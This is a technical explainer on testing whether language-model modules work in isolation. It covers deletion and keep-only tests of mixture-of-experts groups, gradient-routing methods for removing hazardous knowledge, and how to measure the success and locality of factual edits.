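Wang, Bhagia and Min test whether a group of experts can work alone. To choose the group, they run example questions from one subject through the full model, average each expert's routing probability over all tokens, and keep the experts with the highest averages in each layer. They discard the others and test the reduced model on new questions from the same subject. A single prompt is enough to choose a good group, as long as it includes several worked examples.

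EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average across the subjects of MMLU and MMLU-Pro with a quarter of its experts, and about 3 with an eighth. The standard model lost about 10 points with a quarter and about 15 with an eighth. The table gives EMO's accuracy in per cent for each group size.

| Experts kept in each layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
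| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and the full EMO model scores 17.8 points higher. With only 16 experts kept, the model loses 2.9 of those points, or about a sixth, and with eight it loses more than a third. A loss of 15 points would leave the standard model barely better than guessing. The GSM8K column is weaker evidence because even the full model solves only 12% of the problems.

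Several controls support the result. The accuracy of randomly chosen groups quickly fell to the level of guessing as the groups got smaller, so the choice of experts matters. A more elaborate selection method worked about equally well for EMO, and the standard model still did poorly at small sizes when it was used. In the smaller runs, groups of 32 and eight experts from EMO matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch, except on MMLU's "other" category, a collection of unrelated subjects, where they did worse. Wang, Bhagia and Min left this category out of their averages and take the worse performance on it as a sign that EMO's abilities are localised, since no small group covers such a mixture.

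An earlier design with the same goal, ModuleFormer (2023), did worse. Its training objective increases the mutual information between tokens and experts, which makes the choice of expert easier to predict from the token. Its developers compared it with ordinary networks but not with standard mixture-of-experts models. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce it, it did no better than a standard mixture-of-experts model and deteriorated markedly once they kept fewer than 40% of the experts. They had an interest in the outcome, but they note that the deterioration agrees with the original paper's figures. Predictable routing is apparently not enough to make a small group of experts work well without the rest.

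A standard model can acquire some of this ability late in training. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained one for 1 trillion tokens and imposed document pools only in the final 50 billion. With only 32 experts, it scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO. With all its experts, it scored 42.3%.

### Why deletion needs its own test

The keep-only test shows that a group of routed experts is sufficient for a subject, but not that the others lack knowledge of it, because it removes them without testing them. Some of the knowledge could also be in the attention layers or the shared expert, which the test always leaves in place.

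The groups for different subjects must also overlap. Wang, Bhagia and Min chose a group of 32 experts per layer for each of 16 MMLU subjects. That makes 512 places in each layer for only about 128 experts, so each expert belongs to four groups on average. Deleting the group for medicine would therefore remove experts that other subjects use, and the keep-only results don't measure how much performance on those subjects would fall.

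This matters little for someone who only wants a small medical model, but a great deal for another use that Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest, switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in products for children. That use needs a deletion test. The tester blocks the group of experts for a subject in every layer, so that the router chooses among the remaining experts, and measures how much performance drops on that subject and on every other one. As a control, the tester does the same with random groups of experts. The tester also compares the blocked model with a similar model that never trained on the subject. If the blocked model does better on that subject, it still has some of the knowledge.

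Blocking an expert differs from replacing its output with zero because another expert takes its place. This makes blocking a realistic test of what the remaining experts can do, but the substitute may add a signal that later layers cannot use. Comparing the results with those for the random groups helps separate this general disruption from the loss of ability in the subject.

Wang, Bhagia and Min propose deletion as a future use of EMO but do not report a test of it. Salomone and colleagues ran most of such a test on Command A+, a standard model without document pools. They formed six groups of 16 experts, one for each of three languages and three kinds of task, from experts that the router favoured for that subject. They recorded their predictions before blocking any experts. A group counted as a module if blocking it damaged its own subject clearly more than blocking random groups did,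 and damaged every related subject at most a third as much as its own. For a language, only other languages counted as related. The table shows the increase in loss per token.

| Group blocked | Own subject | Random groups (upper limit) | Worst damage to a related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
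| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics meet both conditions on these figures, though Spanish does so by only 0.002. When Salomone and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty of each estimate, only Arabic still met them. They suggest that a router can separate a language with its own script and vocabulary more easily than a skill that shares its computations with others. But Chinese also has its own script, and its group did not meet both conditions, so script alone cannot explain the result.

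Whether a group looked selective also depended on how they measured damage. Blocking the mathematics group looked selective when they measured the loss on written solutions, but accuracy fell by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general knowledge. Blocking the code group raised the loss on text about programming, yet the model solved as many of 60 programming problems as before. The accuracy tests were small, with only 25 questions in mathematics, so these differences are uncertain. A deletion test should therefore use at least two collections of text and measure both loss and accuracy.

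To show that their method can detect modules where they exist, Salomone and colleagues also applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier work had reported separate experts for languages and for tasks. They found the same separation. But their result for this model concerns which experts the router uses, so it does not show that the deletion step would detect a true module. EMO would be a better control because Wang, Bhagia and Min released it with its standard counterpart. If document pools do separate subjects, blocking a group of experts should do more selective damage in EMO than in the standard model.

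Some designs move hazardous knowledge into separate parts of a model so that those parts can be deleted, as in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their designers choose in advance what each part should contain, whereas EMO's groups form during training and a tester has to find them afterwards.

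## Testing parameters reserved for one body of knowledge

A designer who wants to be able to remove one body of knowledge from a network can reserve some parameters for it before training. The tester then knows which parameters to delete, but not how much of that knowledge the rest of the network has also learned.

### How training assigns knowledge to a place

For each weight, training calculates a gradient, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the loss. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, multiplies chosen gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 leaves a gradient unchanged, and 0 blocks it. The network still uses all its weights to make the prediction, but the example mainly changes the weights in the chosen region.

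In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version, selective gradient masking. It divides the parameters into reserved and general ones, and treats three kinds of training example differently:

| Training example | Parameters used | Parameters updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | All | Reserved only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
| Confidently labelled as another topic | General only | General only |

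The last kind of example trains the general parameters to work without the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The two versions block gradients at different points. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations in a few layers. Training computes gradients backwards from the output, so masking one activation also changes the gradients of earlier weights. Target examples can still update the weights that carry a layer's results back into the running vector. Shilov and colleagues computed all the gradients normally and then set those of the general parameters to zero. When they tried Cloud and colleagues' 2024 version on Wikipedia, the model finished training with roughly the same losses as a model trained on filtered data had reached after 20% of its training.

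### Removing Spanish and removing biology

Data filtering is an alternative that deletes the labelled target text before training. In the bilingual test, Shilov and colleagues compared it with masking on a 64-million-parameter model, with about 3% of the attention heads and feed-forward units in each layer reserved for Spanish. They left varying shares of the Spanish stories unlabelled, as an imperfect classifier would. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, masking gave a higher Spanish loss than filtering at any given English loss, and its final Spanish loss almost matched that of a perfect filter. But its final English loss was only about as low as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

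The second test used English Wikipedia and a model of 254 million parameters, with one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 units reserved for biology. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, because those also contain some biology.

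Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Shilov and colleagues converted them into differences in training compute. They trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted the curve $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $C$ is the training compute. A penalty of 6% means an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 94% of the compute.

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
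|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |
| Biology filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Stricter filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general topics because they trained for the same number of steps and so saw more general text. Masking therefore harms general performance more, relative to filtering, than the 6% suggests. On the neighbouring topics, masking does less damage than the stricter filter but much more than the biology filter. The trade-off was similar when Shilov and colleagues targeted military history and warfare instead.

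### Why filtering is the comparison that matters most

A high loss after removing a module means little unless we know the loss of a model never trained on the topic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* illustrates this with tests of gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a design that adds a small feed-forward module to every layer for each removable topic. One experiment used children's stories on 48 topics, four of them removable. The table shows compute ratios, where 0.77 means that an ordinary model trained on all the data reached the same loss after 77% of its training. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions on the target text.

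| | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Models that never saw the removed topics still scored a ratio of 0.78 on them, because children's stories share most of their words and grammar whatever they are about. A ratio of 0.77 after removal therefore doesn't mean that removal failed. A model trained on data filtered with accurate labels shows the effect of complete removal, and a model that does much worse than this on the target has probably suffered other damage.

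### Telling removal from suppression

A network can also have a high loss on a topic even when it retains the relevant information. Suppose deleting the reserved parameters divides the probability of every Spanish word by 1,000 but leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The loss rises by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ per token, although the model still ranks the possible Spanish words as it did before. Shilov and colleagues therefore calibrate the loss. They add one adjustable number to the output score of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and train these numbers to reduce the loss on both languages, with English counting 100 times as much as Spanish. This can reverse a general suppression of Spanish words, but it cannot restore information about which word fits a particular context. They calibrate the filtered models in the same way.

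An average loss can also hide an uneven effect. If one biology token in 50 became almost impossible for the model to predict, the average would rise even if the model predicted the other 49 as well as before. Shilov and colleagues found that masking moderately raised the loss on many biology tokens, which they take as a sign of broad removal. By contrast, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* found that the damage in GRAM was concentrated in a few specialist tokens, and treats this as evidence that the module held specialist knowledge. Either pattern could come from real removal, since most words in a virology paper are ordinary English. A more informative test is whether the losses rise on the same tokens as in a filtered model.

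The tester should also measure performance on the target before deleting the reserved parameters. In the Wikipedia model, the biology penalty was already 85% before deletion, so the model had never learned biology well. This is a problem for a developer who wants to give trusted users the complete model. With more reserved units and looser masking, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after.

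The most demanding check is relearning, in which the tester trains the model on the target topic after the removal and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. If the knowledge was only suppressed, a little training may restore it. Shilov and colleagues trained on equal amounts of biology and other text until the biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything. They also tested RMU, a standard unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce scrambled activations on the target text.

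| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Biology filter | 85 million tokens |
| Stricter filter | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

The sevenfold advantage over RMU shows only that masking beats a method whose effects are easy to reverse. The match with filtering is stronger evidence, because it means the masked model had about as much to relearn as models that had never trained on the labelled biology articles.

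However, the masked model was also slightly worse in general, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test starting from earlier versions of the filtered models that matched the masked model on general text. The masked model still took about as long to relearn biology as the one with the biology filter. But its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests to them that part of the removal was superficial.

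The result also depends on how much training the tester allows. In its larger experiments, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* fine-tunes on a fixed sample of about 0.5 million tokens per topic and records the best loss. This represents an attacker with little data, so it cannot show how well a model would resist fine-tuning on 92 million tokens. Slow relearning also doesn't protect against a user who puts the missing information in the prompt. Filtered models can use such information, and Shilov and colleagues expect that masked models can too.

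### Absorption and leakage

If a filter misses some target text, that text stays in the training data and the whole network can learn from it. With masking, unlabelled target text can also update every parameter, but Cloud and colleagues propose that a process they call absorption reduces this problem. Labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved parameters. These features also become active on similar unlabelled examples and improve the predictions, leaving less error for the general parameters to learn from.

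Reserved parameters can absorb knowledge from unlabelled text only if they are active on it. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from those that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of these stories had labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, though it also harmed performance on the other stories. They compared it with DEMix, which has one expert for the target stories and another for everything else, and runs only one at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went to the general expert, so the forest expert could not absorb them. Deleting the forest expert therefore removed the topic only when every forest story had a label.

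Absorption can also extend to related words. In a model of 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only predictions of the word "California" to a single dimension of the running vector. That dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients of their bilingual model. With the masks turned off, Spanish text produced much larger updates in the reserved parameters than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. But the general parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. Update size therefore cannot fully explain why so little Spanish stayed in the general parameters, and the researchers suggest that update direction matters too.

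To measure leakage, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. They then found the amount of Spanish that gave an ordinary model the same Spanish loss as the masked model after deletion. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label, and the masked model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore

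$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from all the Spanish that the filter misses.

Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it was between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. The trend is more impressive because the number of reserved feed-forward units stayed at 64, so their share of each layer fell from 12.5% to 3.1%. But Shilov and colleagues did not calibrate the losses in this experiment. If deletion suppressed Spanish words in general, the leakage figures are too low. The trend is also weak evidence about models thousands of times larger, because it covers only an eightfold range of very small ones.

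A test at 800 million parameters supports the claim that masking tolerates missing labels. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* removed the labels from half of the training data. The compute ratio on removed topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering, so GRAM removed much more. However, the labels were removed at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss a particular kind of text, such as papers that describe a virus in unusual terms, and features learned from the labelled papers may not respond to that text. The developers of GRAM list such non-random errors as an open question.

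### Results in larger models

The models of Shilov and colleagues are too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities, so their only evidence is losses. Cloud and colleagues used a larger model, with 700 million parameters, and routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 feed-forward units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these units raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology, but by 1.94 on general text. The removal was selective only after they briefly trained the model on general text to repair the damage, and on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. The loss was then still 0.18 above its original level on the biology text, compared with 0.03 on general text.

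*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports training GRAM models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their removable topics were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which together made up about 1% of the data. At every size, GRAM performed similarly to a filtered model on the removed topics, and both fell further behind an ordinary model as size increased. The two largest sizes had only one run each. These comparisons are relative, and the developers note that larger models still have more knowledge of the removed topics in absolute terms.

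A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were correct. It trains one model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each removed topic. GRAM did better when labels were missing or several modules were switched on together, so its more complicated training is most likely to be worthwhile in those cases. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

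### Moving knowledge out of existing models

All these methods require training a model from scratch. In October 2026, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* described an attempt to relocate hazardous knowledge within three existing mixture-of-experts models. The method works as follows:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favours most on hazardous text relative to general text. Add a copy of each, and scale down the originals.
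2. Continue training. Hazardous text can update only the new experts, and general text only the original ones, while both train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply RMU to the remaining network to suppress what is left.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuning in the last three rows used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with no life-science material.

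| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| New experts deleted, RMU, then fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the new experts attached, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

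Deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place, but its effect was specific. Intern-S2 scored 64.3% after the new experts were deleted and 78.9% after the same number of random original experts were deleted instead. RMU accounts for much of the final drop, however, and fine-tuning largely reverses RMU. The paper reports that removing the new experts from Qwen3.5 lowers its score by 48.4 points, but this compares two versions in which RMU has already suppressed the knowledge in the rest of the network. Before RMU, removing them lowered the score by 18.9 points.

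The last row applies to a developer, who can attach the new experts during fine-tuning, so that they take up most of what the model relearns, and delete them before release. Someone who downloads the released model does not have those experts, so the second-to-last row better indicates what happens if that person trains it further. Scores in that row recovered to between 56% and 65%, even though the training data contained no life science. These scores are still lower than after RMU alone, so relocation helped but did not remove the knowledge. The most informative comparison would be with versions of these models trained without the hazardous text, but none exist.

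### Overlapping knowledge and the choice of label

Relocation also removed harmless biology knowledge. The relocated Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on ten biology and health subjects in MMLU, against 85.8% after RMU alone. On the other subjects, the scores were 83.2% and 84.2% respectively. These results and the 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment in the Wikipedia test suggest that such methods remove a region of related knowledge and not just the dangerous part. Cloud and colleagues point out that some of this loss may be unavoidable, since making a biological weapon requires much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology. A reserved module can at best improve the trade-off between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping harmless knowledge.

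The amount of harmless knowledge that disappears also depends on what the labels refer to. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) label text by its source instead of its topic. They trained a model of 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that are always active and 8,000 others, of which 100 are active for each article, chosen according to its title. Two articles share $100 \times 100 / 8{,}000 = 1.25$ of these on average. A fact that occurs in one article tends to end up in that article's neurons, because few other articles overwrite them, while a fact that occurs in many articles ends up in the neurons that are always active.

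They removed an article by running the model with the neurons of the most similar other article in place of its own. The model lost most facts that only the removed article contained but kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate. But switching neurons leaves the article's knowledge in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could switch it back on. Deleting the article's 100 neurons would be permanent, but each of them also serves about 75,000 articles.

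Removing a source is appropriate when a publisher withdraws an article, because the model should keep whatever it could have learned elsewhere. This method is a poor fit for hazardous knowledge, since instructions that appear in two articles would remain in the model if only one were removed.

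## Designing a test of whether edits stay local

Some designers want to edit what a module holds rather than delete the module. They may claim that the network stores a feature or fact in one known place, such as a sense vector, a code or an entry in a memory table, and that editing it there changes the matching behaviour without side effects. A deletion test can't confirm this, as the example of the almost silent adder showed, so the tester has to make the edit.

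### The procedure

1. Predict the site from the design before editing anything, and fix how many parameters the edit may change. Someone who tries twenty sites and reports the best one has only shown that some site works.
2. Collect prompts for every measure in the table below, and record the unedited model's output probabilities on them.
3. Tune the editing algorithm on facts that are not part of the test.
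4. Edit only the predicted site, then run all the prompts again.
5. Repeat this for many facts and run the controls.

Suppose the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome:

| Measure | Example prompt | Desired answer | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct success | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome | The site has too little influence on the answer |
| Edit generalisation | To climb the Eiffel Tower, book a flight to | Rome | Other wordings reach the fact by another route |
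| Locality, same subject | The Eiffel Tower was completed in | 1889 | The site holds the whole subject, not one fact |
| Locality, similar subject | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris | Related facts share the site |
| Locality, distant subject | The chemical symbol for gold is | Au | The site does general work |
| Edit propagation | The country that contains the Eiffel Tower is | Italy | The model stores consequences separately or fails to derive them |
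| General loss | Ordinary text | No change | The site does general work |

A poor editing algorithm can also cause any of these failures, so a failure counts against the design only if other algorithms fail at the same site.

### Measuring success and generalisation

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score direct success as a share of the largest possible improvement:

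$$\frac{p^*(\text{new}) - p(\text{new})}{1 - p(\text{new})},$$

where $p(\text{new})$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p^*(\text{new})$ its probability afterwards. If the edit raises "Rome" from 0.05 to 0.81, the score is $0.76/0.95 = 0.8$. The same formula applied to reworded prompts measures generalisation.

In natural text, several continuations are usually acceptable, so a test should not require the model to give any one of them a probability near 1. In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) count an edit about a country's capital as successful if the model gives the capital a probability of at least 20%, which means a loss of at most $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$. They make each edit from one simple statement, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and test it on whole paragraphs that lead up to the fact.

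Many published success rates for edits come from easier conditions than real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct three language models' wrong answers to questions from ordinary question-answering tests. The edits succeeded 95.6% of the time on average by the usual measure, but 38.9% of the time when the models had to answer as they would for a user.

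Two features of the usual measure explain most of the gap. The first is teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer while it predicts the next one, so a mistake cannot lead to further mistakes. The second is that the output is cut off at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have added. For example, one edited model correctly answered "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this cutoff by editing Llama-3-8B with ROME, a method that rewrites one feed-forward weight matrix so that a subject's name retrieves a new answer. Another language model, used as a grader, accepted 95.4% of the shortened answers but only 47.8% of the complete ones. A tester should therefore let the model finish and grade the whole answer.

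An edit can generalise poorly even when the model doesn't store the fact in several places. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In these models, the activation that retrieves a fact depends on the wording of the sentence and on which of the fact's two names is visible. In one model, an edit fitted in one direction left accuracy on reversed questions almost unchanged, at 22.5%. Fitting the edit to many partly hidden versions of the statement, in both directions, raised accuracy to 63.2%. Both edits changed the same early feed-forward block, so the first failed because it covered too few of the routes to that block.

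### Measuring locality

For prompts that the edit should not affect, Hase and colleagues measure how much the probability of the new answer moves:

$$1 - \frac{|p^*(\text{new}) - p(\text{new})|}{\max\big(p(\text{new}),\, 1 - p(\text{new})\big)}.$$

If the edit raises the probability of "Rome" for the Louvre from 0.02 to 0.12, the score is $1 - 0.10/0.98 = 0.90$. But the score only measures changes in the probability of "Rome", so it could stay close to 1 even if the edited model answered "London" for the Louvre.

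Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, recommend comparing the model's whole output before and after the edit. One measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{p^*(w)},$$

where the sum covers every possible next token $w$. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "London" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, then $D = 0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1 \ln 0.25 \approx 0.23$. An easier number to interpret is the share of prompts on which the most likely next token stays the same.

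Liu and colleagues showed how much the choice of measure matters by making 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT, a relative of ROME that changes many facts at once across several layers. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge. At the usual setting, the model preferred the old answer to the new one on 87.7% of the prompts that should not have changed, compared with 89.3% before editing, but its most likely next token had changed on 23% of them. When they varied the setting 10,000-fold, the standard score, which measures preference for the old answer, moved by less than 3 points, while the share of prompts that kept the same most likely token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%. Some of the token changes may be harmless rewordings, since the comparison covers only the first token of the answer, so a tester should also read some complete answers.

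Comparing a model's answers before and after an edit also avoids penalising it for questions it already got wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the unedited Llama model's answers to a standard set of locality questions matched the official answers only about a third of the time.

An edit that does nothing is perfectly local, so *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) treats locality scores as invalid when edit success is low. In an extreme case, Yang and colleagues tested models after 1,000 edits with GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights. Locality was perfect in all three models, but at most 2.2% of the edits worked in realistic use.

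### Hard negatives and the bound on overall loss

Hard negatives are texts that are closely related to an edit but that the edit should not affect. For edits about capitals, Hewitt and colleagues use paragraphs that mention the country but should continue with a different city in it. For edits about chief executives, they use companies that were not in the edits, to check whether the model has started naming the people from the edits everywhere. They measure the model's loss on the correct continuation.

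The same-subject prompts in the table are also hard negatives, and current methods often fail on them. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited three models with MEMIT and asked about a different property of the edited subject. In 70% to 75% of cases, the models gave the newly inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one, compared with 2% to 6% before editing. For the same property of a different subject, the figure was 18% to 21%, up from 10% to 16%. The edited models had come to associate the new answer with the subject's name. A built-in module that the network selects by name alone could have the same problem.

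Hard negatives cover only the side effects that the tester thought of. To limit the rest, Hewitt and colleagues require the edited model's average loss on general text to satisfy

$$\frac{L_{\text{edited}}}{L_{\text{original}}} \le 1 + \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.001, 0.0001 or 0.00001. If the original loss is 3.0 and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the loss may rise by at most 0.0003. They use a ratio because the same absolute rise matters more in a model whose loss is already low. The bound also makes comparisons fair, since an algorithm can often achieve more edits by doing more damage.

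Even a strict bound on the average loss cannot replace hard negatives. An edit could add 10 to the loss on one token in 40,000, dividing that token's probability by about 22,000, and the average would rise by only 0.00025. If the damaged tokens were all names of French landmarks, the model would stay within the bound but fail on the facts nearest to the edit.

### Measuring propagation

Propagation depends on the model's reasoning as well as on the edit. Researchers usually test it by asking the model to complete a sentence such as "The position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", after editing who the father is. Ye and colleagues found that edited models often just repeated the inserted answer. They then put similar questions to the models as a chatbot user would and let them write freely. A second language model graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 100:

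| Model | Unedited | Edited with ROME | Edited with MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

After Qwen was edited with ROME, 81% of its correct answers stated the edited fact first and then worked out the consequence. A tester should therefore ask questions both with and without written reasoning. If an edit propagates only when the model reasons in writing, the model can use the edited fact in later steps but does not combine it with other facts in a single pass.

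Ye and colleagues also found that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) can cause an edit to fail, regardless of the site. ROME, MEMIT and many later methods use a rate of 0.5 when searching for a new activation, which pushes the activation far outside its normal range. Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduced MEMIT's unwanted effects more than a separate method designed for that purpose did. Without such tuning, a tester could wrongly attribute effects of the editing algorithm to the module.

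### Where a fact is carried and where to change it

It seems obvious that one should find where a network stores a fact and then edit it there. Hase and colleagues tested this using causal tracing, a method for finding the activations that carry a fact:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
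3. Run the noisy prompt again, but copy in the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the copied activations restore. If they raise the probability of "Seattle" back to 0.47, the effect is $(0.47-0.001)/(0.923-0.001) = 0.51$.

They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and edited each fact at nine different layers. If editing works best where a fact is stored, edits should succeed more at layers with larger tracing effects. For ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. They repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Adding the tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

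ROME succeeded at almost every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. That can't be the only reason tracing explained so little, because the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average across all the methods and goals. Tracing is also imprecise. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording.

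Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. Each layer adds to the vector that passes through the network, so a strong enough signal for "Rome" can determine the answer even if the signal for "Paris" is still there. The best place to edit is then wherever a new signal has the most influence, which may not be where the old fact was stored. So a successful edit does not prove that the model stored the fact at the edited site.

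### Controls

The most important control is to make the same edit at a wrong site with the same number of parameters. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows why the edit needs to be optimised separately for each site. Wang and Veitch tried to make a model's answers more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads whose activations best allowed classifiers to tell true answers from false ones. A simple edit computed from the same activations worked far better on these heads than on random ones. But when they used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to matching the effect of retraining the output weights of every attention layer. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and five of these were enough on their own.

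Wang and Veitch edited a broad tendency, and a single fact might be easier to localise. They also judged the edits mainly by how truthful and informative the answers were, so the sites may have differed in their side effects. In *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such a difference when they wrote 19,086 facts into Qwen3.5-2B, editing one third of its layers at a time. Each third had the same number of trainable parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

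| Layers edited | Direct success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 56.9 | 51.6 | 94.4 |
| 9–16 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 92.7 |
| 17–24 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 74.6 |

Edits to the last third have the highest direct success, but only by a small margin over the middle third, and they do far more harm to other facts. A built-in module should therefore beat the wrong sites on locality when direct success is equal.

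A second control makes an edit of the same size without restricting it to the module. Size can be measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the weights. If the unrestricted edit has no more side effects than the restricted one, confining edits to the module brings no benefit. The tester can also apply the best available editing method, under the same loss bound, to a model without built-in modules that was trained on the same data to a similar loss. This comparison shows whether the modular design makes editing easier.

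Another control disables the site after the edit by replacing its output with a neutral value, as in an ablation test. If the model then answers "Paris" again, it still has the old fact somewhere else, and the edit had only overridden it. Putting the old weights back would not test this, because it would simply restore the old model. The tester should also disable the site in the unedited model. If the fact survives there, it was not stored only at that site.

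### Many edits in sequence

An edit that is harmless alone may do damage when thousands follow it. AlphaEdit, a method from 2025, is designed to prevent this by constraining each edit. A weight matrix $W$ turns an activation $k$ into $Wk$, so a change $\Delta$ doesn't alter the result if $\Delta k = 0$. AlphaEdit multiplies each proposed change by a matrix $P$ that removes the directions used by a sample of facts to be preserved, so that $(W + \Delta P)k = Wk$ for those facts. In practice the equality is approximate, and it is not guaranteed for facts outside the sample.

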